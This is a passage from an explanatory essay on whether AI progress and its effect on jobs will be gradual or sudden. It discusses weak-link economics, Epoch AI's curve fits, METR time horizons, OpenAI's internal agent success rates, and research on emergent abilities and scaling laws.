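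The falling failure rate might be an illusion created by combining many tasks. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the same curve can arise when each task has a constant failure rate per minute but that rate is higher for some tasks than others. In an experiment that avoids this problem, Zhao had a small reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, work through chains of arithmetic in which each step used the previous result. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 attempts when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the same steps were followed by 24 more. Much of the effect seems to come from the longer lists of numbers in the question, and a second model showed a larger drop on longer chains.

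So p can depend on n, and multiplying accuracy measured on short tasks may overestimate success on long ones. The formula still explains how a small gain can have a large effect on one kind of task. But different jobs tolerate different amounts of failure. Someone who wants ideas for a slogan can use an AI that is right half the time, while a hospital pharmacy can't. By these estimates, AI on the same trend would become reliable enough for the two uses years apart.

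### The last step

A job may also contain a few steps that AI can't do at all. Economists call these weak links, because the worst-performing part limits the output of the whole.

If a job has ten steps that each take a person an hour, and AI learns to do one more of them almost instantly every year, then after one year the worker needs nine hours per job and gets 11 percent more done. Output per worker doubles after five years and reaches ten times the original after nine, and in the tenth year the job no longer needs a person. This growth follows the hyperbola described earlier, 1/(1 − 0.1t), even though automation proceeds at a steady one step a year.

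The effect on workers depends on demand. If customers want the same amount as before, employment falls steadily, by a tenth of the original workforce each year. If customers buy more in proportion to the increase in output per worker, employment stays level for nine years, then drops to zero. Wages might even rise during those nine years, because the remaining human work is scarce and everything else depends on it. In that case, steady employment would be poor evidence that the job was safe.

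The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti model the whole economy around weak links. In their paper *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. Automation helps mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving people to quickly improving machines. It accounts for about half of past economic growth, according to *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of a talk they gave. But an unlimited amount of one input achieves little on its own. Software is about 2 percent of US output, so in their model infinite software would make the country only about 2 percent richer.

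Their forecasts are correspondingly slow. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites a path on which output is 4 percent higher by 2040 and a growth explosion becomes detectable after 2100. Even in their fastest scenario, growth reaches only 13 percent a year by 2040. The blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts at least 30 percent by then because it expects automation to come much earlier.

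Weak links thus delay the gains, but a late surge is still possible. Charles Jones argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that growth will accelerate only after machines have taken over the vast majority of these links. He adds that weak links may also make the dangers arrive sooner. An AI that is superhuman only at software can't run an economy, but someone could use it to break into the financial system, and damage to a single link can be very costly.

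The surge would be more abrupt if the last steps in different industries were held up by the same obstacle. If, for example, AI in law, accounting and engineering lacked only the ability to notice its own mistakes, one advance could complete automation in all three at about the same time. If one industry instead needed better robots, another a change in the law and a third more trust from customers, each could change abruptly while the economy as a whole changed gradually. Charles Jones and Tonetti's slow path is more plausible in the second case.

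### Why the effects might still spread over years

Firms need time to reorganise, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, even if an AI has clearly become better than a worker. A company that has just paid for another system may keep using it until the AI is cheap enough to justify writing that system off. Regulators may require a licensed person to sign a medical report long after doing so has stopped improving the report. These obstacles differ between firms and countries, so switching becomes worthwhile at different times.

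Firms also often shrink by not replacing people who leave. If a tenth of the workers in an occupation leave every year and employers stop hiring altogether, the workforce takes about six and a half years to halve. The effect can therefore be sudden for graduates looking for a first job but gradual for people who already have one.

In some work, being surpassed doesn't mean being replaced. Stafford notes in *Superhuman intelligence already exists* that chess has boomed since machines overtook the champions, with more players and bigger audiences. People want to play against other people and watch them play. This limits the comparison with horses, but only for work in which customers care whether a person does it, and few care about that when it comes to their tax return.

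Andy Jones's last example shows how fast AI can take over a task when these obstacles are missing. He and other long-serving staff at Anthropic used to answer about 4,000 technical questions a month from new colleagues. Six months after Claude became good enough to answer some of them, 80 percent of the questions had stopped coming to him, and Claude was answering about 30,000 a month. There was one employer, no regulator and nothing to install, and a wrong answer usually did little harm. Jones kept his job because answering questions was only part of it.

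### What would settle it

The two sides disagree about how widely switching points vary and whether the obstacles disappear at the same time. Both can accept the same curve of AI ability, so measuring it better won't settle the dispute. Researchers could ask employers what price and failure rate would make them switch, then compare the spread of answers with the yearly improvement in AI. They could also measure success at the reliability each job needs, rather than at 50 percent, and record which steps people still do in jobs that AI has mostly taken over.

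The most informative cases are jobs where AI is already cheap, reliable enough and legal to use. If the sudden view is right, people in those jobs should go from doing most of the work to doing very little within two or three years. If the change still takes a decade, organisations are the bottleneck, and further gains in AI's ability won't speed it up much. Hiring figures should show the difference before total employment does. Pay is harder to interpret, since workers who do the last human step may be earning more than ever just before AI learns to do it.

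## Is overall AI progress smooth? What the measurements show

Researchers now have several years of test results they can use to judge whether AI's ability has risen smoothly. This is a separate question from whether employers switch to AI suddenly, which depends largely on the employers.

The simplest gradual view is that ability follows one steady trend. A singularity would look like a curve that steepens towards a particular date. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares these two shapes and six others with the scores of past models.

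### Eight curves, four measures

Epoch AI used four measures of ability. One was its own ECI, and another was METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. The other two were an index of several mathematics benchmarks and an index from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write code to solve unusual machine-learning problems.

For the mathematics index, the researchers had to compare models that had taken different tests. They gave each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty b, and assumed that the model answers correctly with probability 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))), where a is larger for questions that separate strong models from weak ones more sharply. A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty would answer correctly half the time. The researchers set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scored 130 and GPT-5, from August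 2025, scored 150, as they do on the ECI.

The researchers used the logarithm of time horizons, so a straight line means exponential growth in task length. In the table, y is a model's score, t is time in years, and the other letters are numbers they adjusted to fit the data.

| Curve | Formula | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| One straight line | a + bt | The same gain every year |
| Two straight lines | Separate a and b for reasoning models and the rest | A step, a change of pace, or both |
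| A line with at most one bend | The slope can change once | Perhaps one change of pace |
| A line with a logarithmic term | a + t(b + c ln t) | Very mild acceleration |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | A pace that rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Acceleration that is stronger for larger p |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | A pace that rises by the same percentage each year |
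| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | An infinite score on a fixed date |

A curve with more adjustable numbers usually fits old data more closely, even if it forecasts poorly. Epoch AI therefore judged the curves by their predictions. It fitted each curve to the early part of the record, compared the predictions with the scores of later models, then added one more result and repeated the process. It gave the most weight to errors over the following six months. It also prepared the data in four ways, such as counting only models that set a record, and reached the same broad conclusions each time.

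On three of the four measures, the best predictions came from fitting one straight line to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and another to all other models. Reasoning models started above the older trend and then improved two to three times as fast.

The exception was WeirdML V2, where a single straight line fit the data best. That benchmark gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't focused their recent training on such conditions, so the methods behind the acceleration may not have improved scores on this benchmark. The benchmark also covers only about a year before reasoning models, which may be too little data to show an acceleration.

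The other three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in both fields, so both are well suited to reinforcement learning. AI progress may not have sped up as much in other kinds of work.

### A small step and a lasting bend

In a later update, with data to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that the record ECI score had risen by 14 points a year for reasoning models, compared with 6 for other models. When the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, their trend line was 4.7 points above the line for other models, which is about nine months of progress at the slower pace. AI Impacts' threshold for a substantial jump is more than ten times as large.

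The change of pace mattered more than the step. Within about seven months, the faster pace had added as much to the record as the step had, and its contribution kept growing. Extending the old trend line to June 2026 would have given a record of about 144. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 that month, so the forecast would have been too low by nearly the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

A single gradual trend therefore describes these years poorly. So does a singularity, because the record score has stayed close to a straight line since September 2024. No record-setting model has missed that line by much more than two points, or about two months of progress. Epoch AI can't rule out a hyperbola, because several accelerating curves also did well on individual measures, and a hyperbola looks almost straight when it is still far from the date at which it goes to infinity.

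The record rose at a rate of 18 points a year between GPT-5 Pro in October 2025 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, but this apparent second acceleration depends on the choice of dates. GPT-5 Pro was further below the line than any other record-setter, and no later model in the data, which run to mid-August, beat Claude Fable 5. Including those last two months brings the rate back to about 14. So the doubling of pace that METR found inside Anthropic over roughly the same period hadn't clearly appeared in the public record by August. Epoch AI's line gives a way to check for it later. A model that sets a record in early December 2026 should score about 169, with a 90 percent range from 165 to 175.

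Ordinary changes in how developers trained and ran models explain the bend. Within a few months, developers started using more reinforcement learning, let models use more computation on each answer and had them reason in writing. The changes were too close together for Epoch AI to separate their effects. Reinforcement learning may work only once a model is good enough to succeed some of the time, which could count as a threshold. But passing that point raised the slope and left the curve otherwise unchanged. This looks like a very small case of the pattern Grace noticed in older technologies, where faster progress often followed a jump.

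Even the date of the bend is uncertain. An earlier Epoch AI analysis placed it in April 2024 on the ECI, five months before the first reasoning model, and in October 2024 on METR's time horizon. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* raises the deeper problem that nobody knows whether a point near the top of such a scale represents the same gain in ability as a point near the bottom.

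### Ability in hours of human work

METR tries to avoid arbitrary points by measuring tasks in hours of human work. It times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to AI agents. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported that the time a task takes people predicted an AI's chances of completing it well. The models of early 2025 almost always completed tasks that take people less than four minutes, but fewer than a tenth of those that take more than about four hours.

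METR then fits a curve to each model's results. The odds that a model completes a task that takes people time t are (h/t)^β, where h is the model's time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time. If β is 1, doubling the length of a task halves the odds, so a model with a one-hour horizon would complete four-fifths of 15-minute tasks, a third of two-hour tasks and a fifth of four-hour tasks.

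Finally, METR plots the logarithm of the horizon against each model's release date and draws a straight line through the points. The slope of the line gives the doubling time.

People often misread the result. The hours in a twelve-hour horizon are the time a person would need, and the AI usually needs far less. An AI with that horizon can't necessarily do every job that takes a person twelve hours. In 2025 METR pointed out that models with impressive horizons still couldn't reliably do the work of a remote executive assistant.

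### From seven months to 3.6

METR first estimated that horizons had doubled every seven months since 2019, or grown about 3.3-fold a year (2^(12/7) ≈ 3.3). Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated that the doubling time fell from 210 days historically to about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. He had thought much bigger training runs might produce an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. Developers did the bigger runs, but he saw no very large jump.

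Early in 2026, the forum post *METR Time Horizons* calculated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute spending and could no longer grow so quickly. The slowdown hasn't come yet. METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), put the doubling time at 3.6 months, which is still about tenfold a year (2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10).

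Progress has sped up by a factor of 1.9 on METR's measure and about 2.3 on the ECI. This agreement is encouraging, but both measures rely heavily on tasks that a computer can mark.

The horizons of the newest models are much harder to estimate. Most of the tasks in the original set took people eight hours or less, as METR (2026) explained in February. In January, METR (2026) had enlarged the set and recalculated the horizons of 14 earlier models, and most of the new estimates fell within the old margins of error. Within weeks, a new model was almost too capable for the larger set to measure.

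That model was Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, recalls that in mid-January the record horizon was about five hours and her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in early February, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours. But the 95 percent range ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. If horizons double every 3.6 months, they take about 13 months to grow from the bottom of that range to the top.

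The range is so wide because a model that completes nearly every task has few failures to show where its limit lies. Small choices in the analysis then matter more. When METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake in March, the estimated horizons of recent models fell by up to 20 percent, while those of earlier models changed less. Lee (2026) warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the most famous chart in AI might soon be obsolete. The November update postpones the problem by adding much longer tasks, but METR more often has to guess how long such tasks would take a person.

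### The slope holds up better than the level

In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, the forum user ErnestScribbler (2026) examined how much these guesses matter. METR averages the times of the people who succeeded at a task, leaving out those who failed, and treats the result as exact. Where nobody succeeded, it substitutes an estimate.

ErnestScribbler carried this uncertainty through to the final results. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but the horizons changed much more. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47 percent, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

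The contrast arises because if every task really takes people 2.3 times as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon is also 2.3 times as long, so the line moves up without getting steeper. At the present pace, such an error would change the date on which AI reaches any given horizon by a little over four months.

One kind of error could change the slope. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, those tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical professional, and AI would be improving faster than the chart suggests. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this and has asked METR for the data.

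Human time may also be an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results from 228 tasks and 26 AIs to estimate how hard tasks of each length are for AI. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder. Outside that range, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. Getting from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. A steadily improving AI would seem to speed up between 2 and 30 minutes. Leading models crossed that range roughly between early 2023 and late 2024, so time horizons overstate progress in those years, which makes the speed-up since then a little more impressive.

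These measurements don't settle how AI will progress from here. The forum post *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fitted four kinds of curve to METR's results. The curves fit the past results about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

### Work that a computer can't mark

METR's November update also includes tasks that require judgment, and models did badly on them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and the METR researchers who scored the designs considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor welcomed the new tests and said the results didn't surprise him.

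Reinforcement learning works best when a developer can quickly tell a good answer from a bad one. Developers can test a program quickly, but they may need a year to learn whether a new research direction was worthwhile. If this explains why judgment lags behind coding, the gap could last as long as developers lack a fast way to grade judgment.

These results cover only a few tasks at a single point in time. They show that models are weaker at judgment than at coding, but not whether the gap is growing.

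### Inside OpenAI

On 18 November 2026, OpenAI published estimates of how often its coding agents finish real research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October, agents completed an estimated 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13 to 35 percent.

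Success depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. In September, OpenAI had said that its automated research intern could carry out well-defined tasks, including some that take a skilled researcher a few days. These success rates and OpenAI's claim can both be true if the agents can do some very long tasks but fail at many short ones.

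Forecasts of imminent superintelligence tend to rely on METR's chart rather than on figures like these. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that the AI Futures Project has called METR's benchmark "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". The writer and technologist Ramez Naam thinks such extrapolations badly mislead people. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he compares them with the new figures from OpenAI and similar ones from Google, at the difficulty where AI succeeds 80 percent of the time. For models that METR hasn't tested, some forecasters estimate time horizons from ECI scores. Naam finds those horizons are 33 times as long as the ones OpenAI sees in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. The horizons in *AI 2027* are more than 110 times as long as either company's.

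Part of the gap probably comes from whose work is being timed. METR mostly times outside contractors, who have to learn unfamiliar code, while OpenAI estimates the effort of people doing its own research. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* includes one comparison in which contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the software's regular maintainers. If OpenAI's researchers are faster than contractors by a similar factor, the 33-fold gap shrinks to somewhere between twofold and sevenfold.

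The choice of 80 percent also matters. METR's formula has only two adjustable numbers, so the 80 percent horizon isn't a separate measurement. As METR (2026) acknowledges, a model that gets better at very hard tasks can have a lower 80 percent horizon, because the whole curve flattens.

Even a real 33-fold gap might only mean a delay. At a doubling every 3.6 months, horizons grow 33-fold in about 18 months. If horizons on real work grew as fast as those on benchmarks, they would reach each level about a year and a half later. A forecast for 2027 might then come true in late 2028 instead.

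Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening. He says OpenAI's internal horizon at 80 percent success grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations imply. As a rough check, I apply METR's formula to the success rates OpenAI published, taking the middle of its two ranges of task length as 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on the odds of doubling a task's length | down by a half | down by just over a third |
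| Length of task at 50% success | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 15 minutes |
| Length of task at 80% success | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

On this calculation, the 50 percent horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's trend, while the 80 percent horizon barely changed. Agents improved more at long tasks than at short ones, so they now sometimes complete long tasks that used to be beyond them but are still unreliable on short ones. METR could therefore be right about the pace at 50 percent reliability, and Naam at 80 percent.

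Two ranges of task length are very little evidence, and the 80 percent figures are for tasks much shorter than either range. The mix of work may also have changed, because researchers who see agents improving will give them harder jobs, which holds down the success rate even as ability rises.

Unreliable agents are evidently still worth a lot. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that some researchers spend up to $23,000 a day on them. An agent that fails half the time can save a lot of work if a person can spot the failures quickly.

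### Which line would AI cross?

AI is very strong at some tasks and weak at others that seem no harder. Researchers call this unevenness jaggedness, and it makes any single date for human-level AI hard to interpret.

The gap between the kinds of task that agents do best and worst at OpenAI suggests how far apart the dates could be. The odds of success are nearly 4 to 1 for monitoring a training run and 1 to 3 for writing the code that serves models to users, an elevenfold difference. On tasks of two to four hours, the odds rose by a factor of 2.9 in the seven months to October. At that rate, agents would need another 16 months to write serving code as well as they now monitor training runs. This is only an illustration, because the two kinds of task may differ in length. The spread across a whole economy would be larger, since both of these tasks come from the same company.

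An average such as the ECI gives a single date for when AI matches people, but the date depends on which tests go into the average. If Epoch AI replaced half the mathematics tests with tests of judgment, the same models would probably reach the human average later. Requiring AI to match people at everything also gives a single date, when it learns the last skill. By then it might have been far better than people at most other things for years, and many of the effects people associate with AGI would have come earlier.

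A crossing point makes more sense for a particular purpose, such as AI research, but even there AI can have a large effect without every skill. METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the current speed-up at Anthropic, two weeks before reporting that its staff hadn't found one AI-designed test useful. (Anthropic's researchers also use unreleased models, which may have better judgment than the public ones METR tested.)

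For now, people supply much of what AI lacks. At OpenAI, they still set the priorities and decide which ideas and results to pursue. If AI's judgment improves as steadily as its coding has, people's share of the work will shrink gradually, and the transition to automated research won't have an obvious date. If judgment stays poor while everything else improves, it will become the last obstacle, and research could speed up abruptly once it improves. METR has begun to test for this, but drawing a curve would take several more rounds of results.

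## Do single abilities appear suddenly?

A steady overall index can hide sudden changes in particular abilities. An index that combines many tests can rise in nearly a straight line even when one version of a model fails a test that the next version passes. A developer who wants to know whether the next model will be able to break into a bank's network learns little from a forecast of its average score.

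### What scaling laws predict

Developers can forecast very well how accurately a language model will predict text. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. If it gives the true token a probability of p, its loss on that token is −ln p, and developers average this loss over a large amount of text. An average loss of 2.2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 11 percent for the true token.

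Scaling laws describe how the loss falls as models and their training data grow. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) gives the most widely used form, in which the loss is E + A/N^a + B/D^b. N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model), D is the number of training tokens, and researchers estimate the other values from past training runs. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is not perfectly predictable. Training computation is proportional to N × D. If a and b are both 0.3 and the developer uses a hundredfold increase in computation to make N and D each ten times larger, the removable part of the loss halves.

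Even this regularity can be hard to see. Lourie and colleagues trained small models with many combinations of settings, such as how strongly the model adjusts after each mistake. They saw no law when they used four combinations for each model size, but with 256 they found one that accurately predicted the loss of larger models.

A scaling law doesn't show which tasks a model will learn, or when. If one token in 100,000 is part of the answer to a sum, a model that goes from hopeless to perfect at arithmetic might cut its average loss by only 0.00002.

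### The debate up to 2024

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. One example is a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters and about 2 × 10^22 training operations, when the score rose sharply. Google's LaMDA models needed 68 billion parameters and about 10^23 operations, so the threshold did not depend on the task alone.

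Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the scoring created most such jumps. A sum counted as correct only if every digit was right, so the score depended on the accuracies for each digit multiplied together, as with the long tasks described earlier. The table illustrates this for a five-digit answer, assuming that each model is ten times the size of the last and has half the loss per digit, and that errors are independent.

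| Relative size of model | Loss per digit | Chance that a digit is right | Average digits right out of five | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 14% | 0.7 | 0.005% |
| 10 | 1 | 37% | 1.8 | 0.7% |
| 100 | 0.5 | 61% | 3.0 | 8% |
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 78% | 3.9 | 29% |
| 10,000 | 0.125 | 88% | 4.4 | 54% |

The second model gets more than twice as many digits right as the first, but both look incapable of addition if only fully correct answers count. A small test makes the difference even harder to see, because the second model has about an even chance of scoring zero on 100 questions.

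Schaeffer and colleagues tested the explanation on four GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted how many tokens they would have to change to correct each answer, the sudden gains became gradual. When they kept the strict scoring but asked many more questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, they found that more than 92 percent of the reported jumps occurred under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice. That figure is weaker evidence if most of the tests used those rules. Finally, they made image-processing networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by scoring them with a strict cut-off.

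Wei and colleagues had already acknowledged that exact-match scoring could hide gradual gains. On six of their BIG-Bench examples, the loss on the correct answers had been falling while the scores stayed near chance. But they pointed out that this hadn't let anyone predict when the scores would rise, and that some jumps occurred on multiple-choice tests, where the model doesn't have to get a long answer exactly right.

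For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and gave them 12 tests. Models with the same loss did about equally well, whatever their size. On eight tests, scores improved steadily from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, which covered exam questions and mathematical word problems in the two languages, models did no better than chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. This pattern remained when the researchers used smoother scoring.

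For the two sets of exam questions, Du and colleagues also measured the probability each model gave to the correct option, which can rise without changing the model's choice. This probability also began to improve only when pretraining loss fell to about 2.2. Performance then climbed gradually, so the curve had a bend rather than a step. The 2.2 figure is specific to their mixture of text and way of dividing it into tokens, so other developers can't use it as a general warning threshold.

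Some thresholds follow from a model's structure. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer, the kind of network behind modern language models, needs a minimum number of layers to solve at a given difficulty. Changing the scoring rule wouldn't enable a network with too few layers to solve it.

### How many tasks improve predictably?

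These examples don't show how common sudden gains are. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) checked whether scores on 46 tasks from an earlier study followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. Only 18 of the tasks (39 percent) did.

Only one of the five ways a task could fail this check involved suddenness. These were breakthroughs, in which scores stayed low and then climbed steeply. On the other tasks that failed, larger models did worse, or scores rose and then fell, varied too much to show a clear pattern, or showed no trend. The 39 percent figure is therefore evidence that single tasks are hard to predict, but not that most abilities appear suddenly.

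The pattern also depended on the experiment. Scores on a test of common sense rose and fell in one study but improved consistently in another, which differed in the number of answer choices and in other ways. A reading test showed no trend in the second study because its models covered too narrow a range of loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho accept that better methods might make more tasks predictable.

Researchers at Apple have since had more success at predicting accuracy. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues trained models of up to 17 billion parameters for *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) and measured their accuracy on 12 well-known tests. They found that −ln Q is close to A/C^α, where Q is accuracy adjusted for guessing, C is training computation, and A and α are fitted separately for each test. This gives an S-shaped curve, flat at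 first, then steep, then flat again. From smaller runs, they predicted the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much computation, with an average error of about two percentage points.

But when they fitted the curves, they left out runs that scored less than five points above chance, because those results were too noisy. Their method can forecast how an ability will grow once it is visible, which is a different problem from forecasting when it will first appear.

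### Same recipe, different results

Luck also affects when an ability appears. A network's parameters start as random numbers, so two models with the same design and data can turn out differently. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained 200 small models at each of several sizes to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models split into two groups, one that had learned a general method and one that mostly failed. The two groups remained when the researchers replaced exact-match scoring with a continuous measure of error.

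The share of successful models grew gradually with size. Suppose the share is 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent at five successive sizes, and a company trains one model at each. It will probably see failures followed by a sudden success, but the first success could easily come at the second, third or fourth size. The company might then conclude that this size is the threshold. Training 200 copies of its largest model to check would be far too expensive.

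Zhao and colleagues did find an abrupt change at a much smaller size. Among models of the same width, highly successful ones first appeared at three layers. Single-layer models failed at every width. So the minimum size for an ability can be well below the size at which most models acquire it.

They also made 80 copies of an existing language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, and reset part of each copy to random values. They then trained each whole copy further and tested it on multiple-choice exam questions. With a certain mix of training data, some copies scored near zero and others scored at least 25 percent, the score expected from guessing among four options. The groups differed mainly in whether the copies had learned to answer in the right format. A sudden rise in exam scores may therefore reveal little about a model's knowledge.

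In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked inside five small models during training, using ten copies of each. The models had 14 to 410 million parameters. One task was to continue a repeated list of numbers. The probability a model gave to the right answer stayed very low, then rose sharply between two saved versions. Copies of the same model learned the task at different times, and some of the smallest never did.

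The jump coincided with a change in the model's attention patterns, which determine what earlier tokens it uses to predict the next one. Baherwani and colleagues copied the new patterns from 16 of the model's components into the version saved just before the jump, and this alone gave that version most of the ability. Because they used the same continuous score throughout, this is strong evidence that the change took place inside the model.

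Abrupt changes like this are compatible with smooth scaling laws. If a model learns thousands of small skills abruptly but at different times, each one barely affects the average loss, so the loss falls steadily. Nobody has shown that all of a large model's abilities arise this way, and the abilities in these experiments were much simpler than the ones people fear AI will develop.

### Forecasting an ability before it appears

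In 2026, several researchers tried to predict what a model would learn next. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tracked how models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters learned 91 simple tasks. The models learned the tasks in a similar order. The rank correlation between pairs of models averaged 0.81, where 1 would mean the same order. Copying came first, and multi-step arithmetic came much later. Tasks that combined two skills, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING", usually came after the separate skills.

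Liu and colleagues then compared the internal activity associated with different tasks. They predicted each combined task's learning curve from the curves of tasks with similar activity, without testing the model on the combined task during training. The predictions accounted for 68 to 84 percent of the variation, depending on the model.

Researchers can also anticipate an ability by testing how well a model predicts a good solution that it cannot yet produce. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) measured how well models predicted each token of expert solutions. A model that fails a problem may still assign high probability to the crucial steps when given the steps before them. The researchers used these measurements to forecast accuracy over an 18-fold increase in computation, with about half the error of existing methods.

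The most direct test so far is *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026), by Gunner Levi Howe, an independent researcher. Howe studied induction, the ability to notice that a sequence has occurred before and continue it in the same way. Thirty tiny models that differed only in their random starting points acquired induction after 5,650 to 7,400 training steps. Howe watched for an earlier change, when part of the model begins attending to the previous token. This change came a median of 975 steps before induction, which gave a warning about 15 percent as long as the training run.

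Howe fixed the forecasting rule before testing it on new models. The ability appeared within the predicted 300-step window in ten out of ten models with a changed design, and in nine out of ten trained on a different artificial language. A rule based on falling loss ranked the original 30 models equally well but gave only 50 steps' notice.

The rule also failed badly in one test. Howe built a language in which attending to the previous token was useful for other reasons, then trained ten models that could never learn induction. The rule gave a false alarm for all ten. Requiring an early sign in the model's behaviour as well removed the false alarms. The rule also assumes a fixed delay between the alarm and the ability, but that delay more than doubled when Howe halved the size of the adjustments made at each training step.

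Howe could build the alarm because researchers already knew which internal change comes before induction. They may not know what to watch for before a model gains an ability such as planning a cyberattack. These studies show that such forecasts are possible in simple cases, but none predicted a new ability in a leading company's model, so they don't show that developers can rely on the forecasts.

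### Ability has no natural unit

Even with perfect tests, people could disagree about whether an ability had grown suddenly. As with the overall indices, nobody knows whether equal gains in score are equal gains in ability, so a curve can look straight or bent depending on the scale.

In the example below, the odds that a model succeeds at a task grow tenfold each year. All three columns describe the same results.

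| Year | Success rate | Attempts per failure | Logarithm of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.01 | −2 |
| 2 | 9% | 1.1 | −1 |
| 3 | 50% | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 91% | 11 | 1 |
| 5 | 99% | 101 | 2 |

The same progress speeds up and then slows down when measured by success rate, accelerates throughout when measured by attempts per failure, and is perfectly steady when measured by the logarithm of the odds. Researchers routinely choose between such measures. *Universal scaling law* (2026) describes one set of scores on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, both as an S-shaped curve in accuracy and as a power law in a version of the log-odds.

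Some claims hold on every scale that keeps better results above worse ones. If one model beats another on a test, it still does when the scale changes. If a model passes the average human score in March, it does so in March on every such scale, because the human score is converted too. The date does depend on which people took the test. A completely flat stretch stays flat, and two separate groups of results stay separate. The findings of Du and colleagues and of Zhao and colleagues are therefore harder to explain away than the jump in arithmetic, though a small enough gain can always look flat.

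A result that falls outside a stated forecast is also surprising on any scale. If a forecaster expects a success rate between 40 and 60 percent, 75 percent is outside the range whatever the units. But the choice of scale can affect the forecast itself. Someone who extends the success rate in a straight line from the first two years in the table expects 17 percent in the third year, while someone who extends the log-odds expects 50 percent, which is the actual result. Similarly, the *Great Eastern* was centuries ahead of one trend in ship size and about a decade ahead of another.

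Descriptions such as "smooth", "accelerating" and "twice as big a jump" can stop being true when the same results are put on a different scale, so they mean little unless the scale is stated. This applies to the ECI and to time horizons too. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the record time horizon from about five hours to twelve. That added more hours than all earlier models combined, but on a logarithmic scale it was a little over one doubling.

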